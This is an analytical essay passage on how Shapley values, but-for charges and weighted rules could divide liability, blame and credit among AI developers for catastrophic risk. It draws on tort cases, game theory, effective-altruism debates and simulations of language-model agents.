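Even a regulator who could estimate every coalition risk would still want to know how the charges would change developers' behaviour. Lando and Schweizer give an example with two firms that can each pollute a river or take care to keep it clean. Somebody else owns the fish, and each fish is worth 1:

| | B pollutes | B takes care |
|---|---|---|
| A pollutes | 100 dead fish | 70 dead fish |
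| A takes care | 70 dead fish | 0 dead fish |

Taking care costs each firm 49. The total cost to society is 98 if both take care, 100 if both pollute and 119 if only one takes care, so both should take care.

Suppose a firm that takes care owes nothing, and a firm that pollutes owes its but-for charge. If B pollutes, A's pollution kills 30 more fish, so A would rather pollute and pay 30 than pay 49 for care. The same is true of B if A pollutes, so it is an equilibrium for both to pollute. The firms then pay 60 in total, and the owner of the fish bears the remaining 40 of the loss. It is also an equilibrium for both to take care, because a firm that polluted alone would owe 70, which is more than care costs.

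Under the Shapley value, if both firms pollute, each owes 50, the average of 70 and 30. Since 50 is more than the cost of care, each firm does better by taking care, whatever the other does.

Legal economists had generally thought the but-for rule was good enough. In 1980 Steven Shavell proved that everyone taking due care is always an equilibrium under it, even when two careless acts would each have been enough to cause the harm. Lando and Schweizer point out that there can be a second, worse equilibrium. The polluters in the example would prefer it, since each pays 30 instead of 49, and they might collude to reach it. But a firm that is unsure what its rival will do may find care safer, because care costs 49 for certain while pollution costs either 30 or 70. In an experiment with a similar game, most people began with the choice that corresponds to polluting, and the group moved towards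 the better outcome only over repeated rounds, which AI developers might not get.

### When every equilibrium has least social cost

Lando and Schweizer prove a general result, which they call the compensation principle. Suppose that anyone who takes due care owes nothing, and that the others' liabilities always cover at least the harm in excess of what would have happened if everyone had taken due care. Then every equilibrium has least social cost. The proof takes four steps:

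1. In an equilibrium, no firm can save money by switching to due care, after which it would pay only for its precautions. Each firm's precautions and liability together therefore cost it no more than due care would.
2. Adding this up over all the firms, their precautions and liabilities cost no more than due care by everyone.
3. The liabilities cover the excess harm, so the firms' precautions plus the excess harm also cost no more than due care by everyone.
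4. Adding the harm that would happen anyway to both sides shows that the social cost in equilibrium is no higher than with due care. Due care has the least social cost by definition, so the two must be equal.

The Shapley value meets both conditions if "absent" means "takes due care". A careful developer is then a null player and owes nothing, and the efficiency axiom ensures that the charges together cover the excess harm. The but-for charge meets both conditions when harms compound, but not when they overlap. Lando and Schweizer also prove a converse. If the liabilities do not cover the excess harm for some combination of choices, then for some costs of care that combination is an equilibrium even though it does not minimize social cost.

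But many other rules also meet the conditions. The law could split the harm equally among the careless, or divide it according to how much each polluted. Charging too much does no damage in this theory, because everyone takes due care and nobody pays. Lando and Schweizer prefer the Shapley value partly for its axioms and partly because it can assign different degrees of responsibility. So the choice between these rules depends on fairness rather than incentives.

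The theorem also assumes that courts know what due care is, that the parties act at the same time and that they can pay. For advanced AI, courts may have to develop the standard of care themselves. In the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ketan Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence law for AI, and expects tort law to be the main way of governing it until regulation becomes stronger. Developers do not act at the same time if one builds on a model that another has already published. Lando and Schweizer suggest that in such cases it may be enough to hold the first party liable.

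In their model, carelessness is also certain to cause harm. If accidents are rare and independent, two careless firms will seldom cause the same harm at the same time, so the worse equilibrium may disappear. It is more likely to remain if the risks are highly correlated, as they would be if several developers' models shared a flaw.

### Charging developers for being active

Some people doubt that any level of care would make advanced AI safe enough. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, declares the development of the most capable models an abnormally dangerous activity. A developer would be liable for catastrophic harm from its models no matter how careful it had been. It could avoid this risk only by not building such models, so we need to ask whether the right developers would stay in business.

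Suppose that three developers are perfect substitutes and the expected harm is $10 billion whether one, two or all three are active. To keep things simple, suppose also that each developer's profit before charges equals its benefit to society. A developer that leaves pays nothing. With all three active, the but-for charge is zero and the Shapley charge is $3.33 billion each. The table shows what happens from there, with benefits in billions:

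| Benefits | Best for society | With but-for charges | With Shapley charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | All leave | All stay | All leave |
| 6, 6, 3 | All stay | All stay | The third leaves |
| 4, 4, 4 | All stay | All stay | All stay, unless one leaves for another reason |

In the first row, the three developers bring benefits of 7.5 and a harm of 10, so society would be better off without them. But if one of them left, its benefit of 2.5 would be lost and the harm would stay the same, and the but-for charge gives it no reason to leave. Elon Musk described a similar situation in remarks that Friedman quotes, saying he had been dragging his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". The Shapley charge of 3.33 is more than each developer's benefit of 2.5, so the developers start to leave. As they do, the charge on each remaining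 developer rises to 5 and then to 10, until none is left.

In the second row, all three should stay, because their benefits sum to 15 and the harm is 10. But the third developer would pay 3.33 to earn 3, so it leaves. Its exit doesn't reduce the harm, so society loses a benefit of 3 and gains nothing. The other two now pay 5 each and stay.

In the third row, each developer earns 4 and pays 3.33, so all three stay. If one went bankrupt, the charge on each of the other two would rise to 5 and they would leave too. Nobody would come back, because the first to return would owe 10. So all staying and all leaving are both equilibria, although society is better off by 2 if all stay. With but-for charges, all leaving is also an equilibrium, but one bankruptcy would not make the other two leave.

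The compensation principle explains why the Shapley charge works only in the first row, where a developer should leave and owes nothing if it does. In the other rows, a developer should stay but owes 3.33 if it does, which breaks the first condition of the theorem.

### Why the charges cannot do both jobs

A developer will take account of its whole effect on the harm only if leaving would save it exactly the amount by which the harm would fall. If absent developers pay nothing, each active developer must therefore owe that amount, which is its but-for charge. These charges generally do not sum to the total harm unless each developer adds the same harm regardless of which others are active.

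Collecting fees from absent developers, or paying them, would not solve the problem. Suppose A and B are substitutes, and the harm is 10 whether one or both enter. Entry should cost A 10 if B is absent and nothing if B is present, and the same holds for B. Each must therefore get a discount of 10 when the other is present. These discounts total 20, but the developers' separate harms exceed their joint harm by only 10. The total charges therefore cannot equal the harm in every case, whatever fixed fees the regulator adds.

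When harms compound, the Shapley charge can be too low to make a developer leave when it should. In the race between A and B, suppose the expected harm is $6 billion with A alone, $4 billion with B alone and $20 billion with both, and the benefits are $13 billion from A and $10 billion from B. Society gains $3 billion if both are active but $7 billion with A alone. The Shapley charges are $11 billion for A and $9 billion for B, so both stay. With but-for charges of $16 billion and $14 billion, neither would stay while the other was active, though either could make a profit alone.

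The same thing happens with spending on safety. If A could reduce the joint harm from $20 billion to $16 billion by spending $3 billion on safeguards, it should do so. But its Shapley charge would fall by only $2 billion, because A and B would split the $4 billion reduction equally. A would pay for the safeguards only if B contributed at least $1 billion. With but-for charges, A's charge would fall by the full $4 billion, so it would pay for the safeguards without B's help.

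But-for charges are therefore better for decisions about entry and safety in a race. They work less well when developers are substitutes, because each can then neglect its safeguards without being charged as long as its rivals do too. Suppose that the total harm is 10 whether A, B or both are unsafe, and A makes its models safe. The total does not change, so A's but-for charge stays at zero and A gains nothing. A's Shapley charge, however, falls from 5 to zero, and B's rises to 10. B then has a strong reason to make its models safe too, which would remove the harm.

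### The debate in effective altruism

People in the effective altruism movement, who look for the ways of giving money or time that do the most good, have had a similar argument about dividing credit for good deeds. They call the but-for amount "counterfactual impact."

Nuño Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argued that people should maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual impact. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they can fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10. The joint project needs both of them, so each would have a counterfactual impact of 15. Each would therefore seem to do better by choosing the joint project, although the separate projects do 20 units of good in total. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so maximising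 Shapley value would lead them to choose the separate projects.

Sempere also gives an AI example in which ten people each replicate and release GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the first release does all the damage. Each person has a counterfactual impact of zero, while the Shapley value gives each a tenth of the damage. He concludes, with what he calls an informal proof, that people who each maximise their Shapley value per dollar will together do the most good per dollar.

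The substitutes with benefits of 6, 6 and 3 are a counterexample to any general claim of this kind. Alice and Bob's case is also less clear than it looks. If Bob has already paid his $1,000 into the joint project, Alice should complete it, because that does 15 units of good and funding her own project does only 10. If she compared her Shapley share of 7.5 with 10 instead, she would fund her own project and waste Bob's money.

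*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, a blog post that draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, defends counterfactual reasoning against an objection. Four people can save 100 lives if they all work together, or 50 each if they work separately. The objection is that counterfactual reasoning would lead them all to join the group rescue and save 100 lives instead of 200. The post replies that such counterexamples fail once we work out the counterfactuals carefully. This is only partly right. Anyone who expects the others to work separately should do the same, but anyone who expects the other three to join the group rescue should join too, because it needs all four people. Counterfactual reasoning allows the better outcome but doesn't guarantee it, just as but-for liability allows both polluters to take care.

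David Manheim (2023), in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, sided with Sempere. He worried that charities were trying to get other donors to pay for things instead of cooperating with them. To show how counterfactuals can mislead, he imagined three teams working on a vaccine, each with an independent 50% chance of success. The chance that a given team is the only one to succeed is 12.5%, so the three counterfactual values sum to 37.5% of the value of a vaccine, even though the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%.

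A commenter, tobycrisford, replied that 12.5% is the correct figure for a team that knows the other two will try. He then gave a case in which following Shapley values does harm. Suppose that a vaccine is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2:

| Teams that try | Expected value | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Two | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Three | 7 | 6 | 1 |

With three teams, each has a Shapley value of 7/3 before costs and 1/3 after them. All three go ahead because this is positive, although the third attempt adds only 1 and costs 2. The Shapley value gives a redundant helper too much credit for the same reason that it charges a redundant polluter for harm that would happen even if it left. tobycrisford added that teams with a shared goal can simply agree among themselves who should try.

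Another commenter, MichaelStJules, argued that Shapley values should be used only to assign credit, because someone who maximises their own share might do useless work to get it. Maximising the sum of everybody's shares is the same as maximising the total, which doesn't require calculating the shares. Manheim then conceded that Shapley values were "the wrong tool". But he did not think it helped to tell people to model counterfactuals better, since this amounts to telling them to get the right answer. His original problem remains, because large donors respond to one another year after year, so none of them can treat the others' decisions as fixed.

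A third commenter, Vasco Grilo, pointed out that the Shapley value equals the counterfactual value if only one person still has a decision to make. Alice would get the right answer if she treated Bob's payment as fixed. But she has to know whether Bob has already decided, and someone who knows that can use counterfactuals correctly too.

### When one more step seems to do nothing

Counterfactual reasoning can also fail when people measure the wrong counterfactual. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, criticise what they call myopic marginalism, the assumption that the next dollar will do about as much good as the last one. The assumption works for mosquito nets but not where progress comes in jumps. They imagine a farmer who needs to move lumps of hardened magma, each of which takes two people to lift. The first worker she hires lifts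 nothing. If she concludes that a second would lift nothing either, she will never clear her field.

A real example is footbinding in China, which lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up. The first families to stop gained little, because others still expected brides to have bound feet. Pauses in AI development could follow the same pattern. A pause by a single company may gain only a few days, but a pause by every company could gain more time than the sum of their separate pauses.

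Côté and Steuwer think the Shapley value could in principle solve this problem, but that we rarely know enough to calculate it. For example, nobody could have said in advance how many families had to give up footbinding for the practice to end.

I think they concede too much to the Shapley value. The farmer needs to know how much each group of workers can lift, and she can then hire the group that is worth the most after wages. Suppose three workers are available for a single lump and each costs 0.3 of the lump's value. Each has a Shapley value of a third of a lump, so hiring all three looks worthwhile, although two could do the job. A regulator deciding how many developers should pause could likewise compare the coalition risks directly.

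### Harm that nobody can pay for

All these charges depend on developers having the money to pay them. Suppose that each firm in the fish example owns only 40. It can't pay more than that, so it would rather pollute than spend 49 on care, whatever its liability and whatever the other firm does. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof.

The harm from an AI catastrophe could far exceed any company's assets. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) asks whether AI companies could pay damages of about $20 billion, most or all of which insurers could cover. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, 800 times as much. Suppose a company with $500 billion in assets creates a 0.1% risk of a $16 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $16 billion, but the company expects to pay only $0.5 billion, so it has no financial reason to spend more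 than that to eliminate the risk.

If the catastrophe ended civilisation, there would be no court to award damages and perhaps nobody to receive them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls existential risks commercially uninsurable, and Trout (2024) notes that governments could not cover the damages either. A financial charge can therefore influence developers only if they pay it in advance, for creating the risk. In the example, an advance charge of $16 billion would give the company a reason to spend up to that amount on removing the risk. The regulator would have to estimate the risk beforehand, and developers would have to let it inspect their work. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, find that many AI laboratories reveal too little about their safety measures and testing for outsiders to verify their claims.

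Trout proposes a compulsory government programme in which developers of large models pay premiums according to their risk and the government covers the damage from disasters. The efficiency axiom would be useful here because the premiums need to cover the programme's expected payouts. For existential risks, however, premiums would be useful only for changing what developers do, and a regulator might do better to forbid the activity than to charge for it.

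### How shared liability would divide the excess

Where victims can still collect damages, other developers could help pay them. The Future of Life Institute's bill would let victims recover full damages from any developer in a model's "chain of development", which includes those that trained the model, substantially modified it or built the model it came from. The developer that paid could then recover part of the money from the others according to their "proportionate causal contribution". The bill lists what a court should consider but gives no formula, and the Shapley value could supply one. Rivals outside the chain would owe nothing under the bill, even if the race with them caused the accident.

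Under Friedman's proposal of shared residual liability, those rivals would cover the unpaid damages in proportion to their riskiness. A formula would estimate riskiness from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. The agency that insures American bank deposits already uses formulas of this kind to set its fees.

Suppose A causes $100 billion of damage and can pay $40 billion, and B's riskiness score is twice C's. B then pays $40 billion of the excess and C pays $20 billion. If the scores depend only on size, B can reduce its share by shrinking but not by taking more care. Friedman wants safer companies to owe less, so the formula would also have to reflect their safeguards. A regulator with estimates of the coalition risks could use Shapley charges as the scores. If these were 9% for B and 3% for C, B would pay $45 billion and C $15 billion. B's charge would include its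 part in any race, but also its separate hazards, which had nothing to do with A's accident.

If the Shapley value were instead applied to A's accident alone, and B and C had made that accident no more likely and no worse, they would be null players and owe nothing. The victims would then go without the $60 billion. Shared residual liability is therefore closer to compulsory mutual insurance than to a division of the harm by contribution. Friedman suggests an explicit antitrust exemption for safety agreements between rivals, so that they can cooperate without fear of prosecution.

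The company that caused the catastrophe pays first so that it has less reason to take risks at its rivals' expense. Friedman worries, though, that this could bankrupt a developer that was close to a safety breakthrough, or that a less scrupulous company might buy what was left of it. The other developers could instead start paying once the damages exceed a fixed sum, and treat the money as a loan for the company to repay.

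The pool would still be too small for the worst cases. If five companies had $500 billion each, their combined $2.5 trillion would cover less than a sixth of a $16 trillion catastrophe, and all five would be bankrupt.

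## Whether the charge tracks blame

Suppose the total risk is 10%, and developers A and B each add 5 percentage points to it, whichever is counted first. A has taken every known precaution, but hundreds of millions of people use its models and some risk remains. B has few users and has taken no precautions. The Shapley value charges each developer 5 percentage points. This seems right if the charge measures how much each contributes to the risk, but unfair to A if it measures blame.

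An ordinary Shapley charge measures only causal contribution, and blame requires more than that. In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) hold people responsible for an outcome only if they can plan and act intentionally, their actions helped to cause it, and they could have acted otherwise. They use the Shapley value to divide responsibility, but avoid the word "blameworthiness" because their method leaves out intentions and values.

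People can also deserve blame for conduct that doesn't affect the outcome. Smith, who was speeding far away from the car at the lookout, is a null player but still a bad driver. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) considers an AI system that decides clear cases itself and refers doubtful ones to a human. If the system gets a case wrong that it should have referred, the paper holds the system and the designer of its referral mechanism responsible, even if the human would also have got it wrong. The null-player axiom would attach no charge to the failure to refer in that case, because referring it would not have changed the outcome.

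### Degrees of causation

Even the idea that causation can be divided into shares is controversial. In *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) ask whether causation comes in degrees, using their own five-author paper as the example. Degrees are easier to accept for general tendencies than for single events. Researchers can measure how much a drug raises the average patient's chance of recovery, but it is harder to say how much it contributed to one patient's recovery. A regulator charging for risk deals with a general tendency, while a court dividing the damages from one catastrophe deals with a single event.

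Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, defend a measure of causal contribution for single events. They begin with the NESS test, and their measure generalises the normalised Penrose–Banzhaf index of voting power. For each player, that index counts the groups that are enough to produce the result with the player but not without it, then divides this count by the sum of all the players' counts.

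In the poisoned pond case, three groups of firms could kill the salmon: firms 1 and 2, firms 1 and 3, and all three. Firm 1 is necessary in all three groups, and firms 2 and 3 are necessary in one each. The index therefore gives them 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, while the Shapley value gives them 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. So people who agree on which groups of firms could have killed the salmon can still disagree about how much each firm caused. The index always sums to one, as efficiency requires, but it violates additivity, so anyone who finds additivity unconvincing has little reason to prefer the Shapley figures.

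### Blame from beliefs and costs

Friedenberg and Halpern introduce blame before they divide anything. They start by defining an individual's blame for an outcome as the extent to which that person believed they could have made it less likely at a reasonable cost. This definition works badly for groups. Suppose 100 fishermen share a lake, and all the fish will die if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so each believes that holding back would not save the fish. Each fisherman's blame is then close to zero, although together they have destroyed the fishery.

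Friedenberg and Halpern therefore measure the blame of each group first. They consider everything the group could have done differently, and for each alternative they calculate

reduction in the probability of harm × (N − extra cost) / N.

The group's blame is the highest figure among its alternatives. The number N determines how much an alternative's cost excuses the group for not taking it. If the fishermen had no common language, coordinating would be so hard that even the whole group would bear little blame. If they could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing, the group's blame would be high. The Shapley value then divides the full group's blame among its members.

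In this model, a group's number is the risk it could have removed, discounted for cost, instead of the risk it would create. Suppose A and B are in a race that creates a 20% risk, and N is $100 billion:

| Who slows down | Risk falls to | Extra cost | Blame of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18% | $10 billion | 1.8 points |
| B | 18% | $50 billion | 1 point |
| Both | 5% | $20 billion | 12 points |

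The developers lose less by slowing down together than B loses by slowing down alone, because B doesn't fall behind when A slows down too. A's share of the blame is (1.8 + 11)/2 = 6.4 points, and B's is (1 + 10.2)/2 = 5.6 points. These shares sum to 12 of the 20 points. The developers could not have removed five of the remaining eight, and they are excused for the other three because of what they would have lost by slowing down. A regulator with a risk budget would still have to account for all eight.

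Blame also depends on what people believe. Friedenberg and Halpern describe a committee of seven that fails to pass a bill everyone wants, because the bill needs four votes in favour and five members vote no. One member who voted no thinks that each colleague had a 60% chance of voting yes, that members could have raised this chance by pressuring one another, and that changing her vote would have cost her 2,000 units. The group's blame is then 0.390 and hers is 0.073. If changing her vote would have cost only 500 units, her blame rises to 0.120. If she thinks pressure is less effective, the group's blame falls to 0.317 but hers rises slightly, to 0.079, because her own vote can matter more when the group has fewer good alternatives.

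A developer that had never thought about catastrophe would be blameless if judged by its own beliefs. Friedenberg and Halpern allow for this by letting society substitute the beliefs that someone ought to have had, as it does for a drunk driver who thought he was safe. Using one set of beliefs for everyone also keeps the shares consistent. If the calculation used each developer's own beliefs, each share would come from a different total, and the shares might not add up to any of those totals.

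Some philosophers doubt that a group's blame can always be divided among its members. In 1968 David Cooper compared such blame to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients rather than in fixed amounts from each. Friedenberg and Halpern think he would reject the efficiency axiom. His argument is a good reason not to treat every point of a Shapley charge as personal blame, but somebody still has to pay for the harm.

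### Weights for misconduct

Courts often combine causation and blame. *How to Share Joint Liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013) shows how to do this with weighted Shapley values, which charge more to those who behaved worse. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) finds the same logic in the Restatement of Torts. Under the Restatement, courts should first divide the damage by causation, then divide each part among those who caused it according to their responsibility.

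Their main example is an English case from 2001, *Webb v Barclays Bank*. Mrs Webb, whose leg was weak from childhood polio, tripped on her employer's badly maintained forecourt. A hospital then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The court valued the harm from the fall at £53,945 and the further harm from the amputation at £112,008. The bank alone caused the first harm. The bank and the hospital trust both caused the second, because she would not have been in the hospital without the fall. The court held the bank 25% responsible for the second harm and the trust 75%.

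| Method | Bank | Hospital trust |
|---|---|---|
| The court's division | £81,947 | £84,006 |
| Ordinary Shapley value | £109,949 | £56,004 |
| 25% and 75% of the whole damage | £41,488 | £124,465 |

The last row shows why the Restatement recommends two steps. If the court had applied its percentages to all the damage, the trust would have paid more than the £112,008 of harm its negligence added.

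Each developer is still charged for its own piece from the proof of Shapley's theorem, but the weights determine how a group shares its joint piece. In the earlier race, the separate pieces are 6 percentage points for A and 4 for B, and the joint piece is 10. With weights of 25% for A and 75% for B, A is charged 8.5% and B is charged 11.5%. If A had never relaxed its safeguards and only B had hurried, a regulator could answer A's complaint about being charged for its rival's haste by giving A a weight of zero and charging it 6%.

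The weights don't lower the charge for A, the careful developer at the start of this section. Its risk and its rival's add, so there is no joint risk to divide and each is still charged 5%. To avoid charging A, the regulator would instead have to define an absent developer as one that takes due care. Since A already takes due care, it would then add no risk and be charged nothing.

When risks overlap, a higher weight can even lower a careless developer's charge. Suppose that A and B are perfect substitutes with a total risk of 10%, and that B has the higher weight of 75% because it is careless. Their separate pieces are 10 points each, and the joint piece is −10. B gets three quarters of this deduction, so it is charged only 2.5%, while A is charged 7.5%. Applying the weights to the dual pattern, in which the joint piece is +10, would reverse these charges. But in a race, the dual would favour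 the careless developer, so the regulator would first have to separate the hazards that overlap from those that compound. Ferey and Dehez avoid this problem because the harms in their main cases all compound.

### Who sets the weights

Weighted values satisfy efficiency, additivity and the null-player axiom, so they still protect a risk budget, but they do not satisfy symmetry. Ferey and Dehez defend dropping symmetry by citing Young, who thought it implausible when the parties differ in some other way that should affect the division.

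However, the charges depend heavily on whoever chooses the weights. For harms that follow one another, as in Mrs Webb's case, Ferey and Dehez point out that the weighted values include every division in which no group pays less than the harm it would have caused alone. Under the theory, the court could therefore have charged the bank any amount from £53,945 to the full £165,953, but nothing outside that range.

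A judge or jury chooses the weights after hearing evidence about a particular accident. An AI regulator would have to rate developers' care before any catastrophe, and developers would have strong reason to dispute the ratings. The regulator would also have to avoid counting care twice, because effective precautions already reduce the risk a developer adds. A higher weight makes most sense for conduct that the coalition risks do not capture, such as hiding test results or provoking a race.

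### Pioneers and followers

Another objection to the Shapley value is that it averages over orders of arrival that never happened. Suppose developer A released a dangerous model in 2024, developer B released a perfect substitute in 2026, and the total risk is 10%. Each is charged 5% because the average includes the order in which B came first.

Baier and colleagues would not object to this. In a standard puzzle they discuss, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle and Suzy's stone arrives first. On some accounts of causation, only Suzy is responsible, but Baier and colleagues hold both equally responsible. They compare the children to two assassins who shoot the same person at the same time, each unaware of the other. It would be odd to excuse one of them because his bullet was slower. The comparison is weaker for AI, since B knew in 2026 that A's model was already available. B might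 have behaved differently if its release could have created a new danger.

Order matters in another way if B builds on A's work. Ferey and Dehez call cases like this sequential liability games. The first party causes some harm, the second makes it worse, and so on, but without the first there would be no harm at all. The Shapley value then divides each new harm equally between the party that added it and everyone before. If A adds 4 points of risk, B a further 8 and C a further 6, the charges are

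- A: 4 + 8/2 + 6/3 = 10 points
- B: 8/2 + 6/3 = 6 points
- C: 6/3 = 2 points.

No party pays for harm that others caused before it arrived. Ferey and Dehez prove that in these games the Shapley value is the only rule that has this property, satisfies efficiency (the charges add up to the total harm), and charges a party that adds no immediate harm the same as the next party in line.

In 1992 Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern proposed averaging only over orders that respect known precedence. With two developers, if A must come before B, only one order is left:

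| Case | A alone | B alone | Both | Shapley charges (A, B) | Charges in the actual order (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is a substitute for A | 10% | 10% | 10% | 5%, 5% | 10%, 0% |
| B builds on A's work | 4% | 0% | 12% | 8%, 4% | 4%, 8% |

Using the actual order is harsh on a pioneer whose rivals merely duplicate its work, but lenient on one whose work makes further dangers possible. In the second row, A is charged nothing for the 8 points that B could not have added without it. The ordinary Shapley value charges A for half of them because the average includes the impossible order, in which B comes first and adds nothing, and A then adds all 12 points. Anyone who thinks pioneers should be held responsible for what others build on their work has a reason to keep that order in the average.

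*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) combines precedence with weights. Its rule excludes impossible orders and makes some of the others more likely. It fills each order from last place to first. At each step, it selects from the players who don't have to come before any other unplaced player, and those with higher weights are more likely to be selected. A correction makes all permitted orders equally likely when the weights are equal.

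In the earlier case, either of two followers, B and C, can use leader A's method to create a 12% risk. The ordinary Shapley charges were 8% for A and 2% each for B and C. If A must come first, its charge is zero and B and C are charged 6% each. If B also has three times C's weight, B comes last three quarters of the time, so B is charged 3% and C 9%. As before, a higher weight lowers a developer's charge when risks overlap.

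Lee and colleagues designed the rule mainly to share credit, for example among people who supply training data. In their tests with images, the ordinary Shapley value gave too much credit to a supplier who had copied other people's data, while the rules that respected precedence could give the copier a negative value. They also used a model that predicts people's incomes to test how much the results depended on the assumed order. Most single changes to the order had little effect, but a few had a large one. AI developers would probably argue most over those few, since it is often unclear who learned what from whom.

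### Tests on simulated agents

In a simulation, researchers can replace an agent's actions and see what changes. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* does this with language-model agents in a simulated economy and a financial market, each with 10 agents, and a social network with 20. For runs that ended in an extreme event, such as violent swings in market prices, the study calculates a Shapley value for every action. To treat an action as absent, the researchers replace it with a safe action chosen by experts and continue the simulation. An agent's share is the sum of its actions' values.

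The researchers then replaced the three or ten actions with the highest scores and measured how much the risk fell. They compared the results with those of random scores and three other methods, two of which simply ask a language model where things went wrong. The table gives three of the results for ten actions:

| Simulation and model | Random | Best other method | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
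| Economy, GPT-4o mini | 8% | 27% | 45% |
| Market, Claude 3 Haiku | 3% | 64% | 78% |
| Social network, Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 33% | 26% |

The Shapley value gave the best result in 24 of 30 comparisons across three simulations, five models and both numbers of actions. But it sometimes failed badly. In the economy run by the model Qwen-Plus, replacing the three highest-scoring actions raised the risk by 32%. An action's Shapley value is an average over many combinations of actions, so a high value does not guarantee that removing the action from the actual run will help.

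A few agents usually accounted for much of the risk. Identifying them helps in deciding which agents to restrict, but it doesn't show that they were to blame. In one market run, the highest-scoring agent had instructions to follow a short-term strategy, so the person who wrote the instructions might deserve the blame instead.

### When doing better increases the blame

In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) compare the Shapley value with four other rules for assigning blame to agents that share a task. As in Friedenberg and Halpern's model, a group's value is how much it could have improved the result while the others acted as they did. The Shapley value lacks a property the three authors want such a rule to have, performance monotonicity, which requires that an agent's blame not rise when it switches to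 conduct that gives a better result and everyone else's conduct stays the same.

An invented AI case shows how this can happen. Developer A is careless, which creates a 20% risk of catastrophe. Developer B has time either to fix its own models or to guard against A's, but not both. If B fixes its own models, the total risk is 20%. If B guards against A's models, the risk from them falls to 4%, but B's own models add 12 points, for a total of 16%. The best result, 0%, would require A to be careful and B to fix its own models.

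| B's choice | Total risk | A's Shapley blame | B's Shapley blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes its own models | 20% | 18 points | 2 points |
| Guards against A's models | 16% | 10 points | 6 points |

B makes the world safer by guarding against A, but its charge triples because the Shapley value also includes the hypothetical case where B's choice would have been a poor one because A was careful.

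Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule can combine performance monotonicity with efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom. Their rule, average participation, satisfies a weaker version of performance monotonicity. It takes the improvement each group could have made, splits it equally among the members who are not null players, and averages over all groups. In the example, B's blame would fall from 4.7 to 2.7 points when it guards against A. But the two developers' blame would total only 14.7 of the 20 points in the first row and 6.7 of the 16 in the second.

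They found a similar trade-off in simulations with four agents, where between one and four of them had to change their behaviour to improve the result. The Shapley value always assigned exactly the total. The but-for rule assigned too much when one agent was enough. When two were needed, it assigned nothing and the Banzhaf value assigned too much.

Uncertainty about what each agent did makes the trade-off worse. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose never blaming an agent more than it would deserve if all the facts were known, following the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Rules adjusted this way assign less blame as uncertainty grows. This may be right for punishment, but a regulator that gave every developer the benefit of the doubt would leave part of the risk out of its budget.

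### Credit for AI

The same questions arise when people divide the benefits of AI. In *AI distribution and Shapley value*, Mulligan (2026) announces a paper that uses the Shapley value to separate what AI companies contribute to their models, such as fine-tuning, from what others contribute, such as algorithms and public training data. He concludes that the income the companies deserve is plausibly small, and he proposes a tax that rises with the ability of the AI system.

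If we count the public as a player when we divide the income, it is hard to justify leaving it out when we divide the risk. Suppose a model needs both public data and a company's training, and creates a 12% risk. The Shapley value assigns 6% to the company and 6% to the people who wrote the data. Those people helped to cause the risk, but hardly anyone would blame them. A regulator could give them a weight of zero and charge the company for the full 12%. With the same weights for income, however, the company would also keep all the money, so the regulator would have to justify using different weights if it wanted to pay the public a share.
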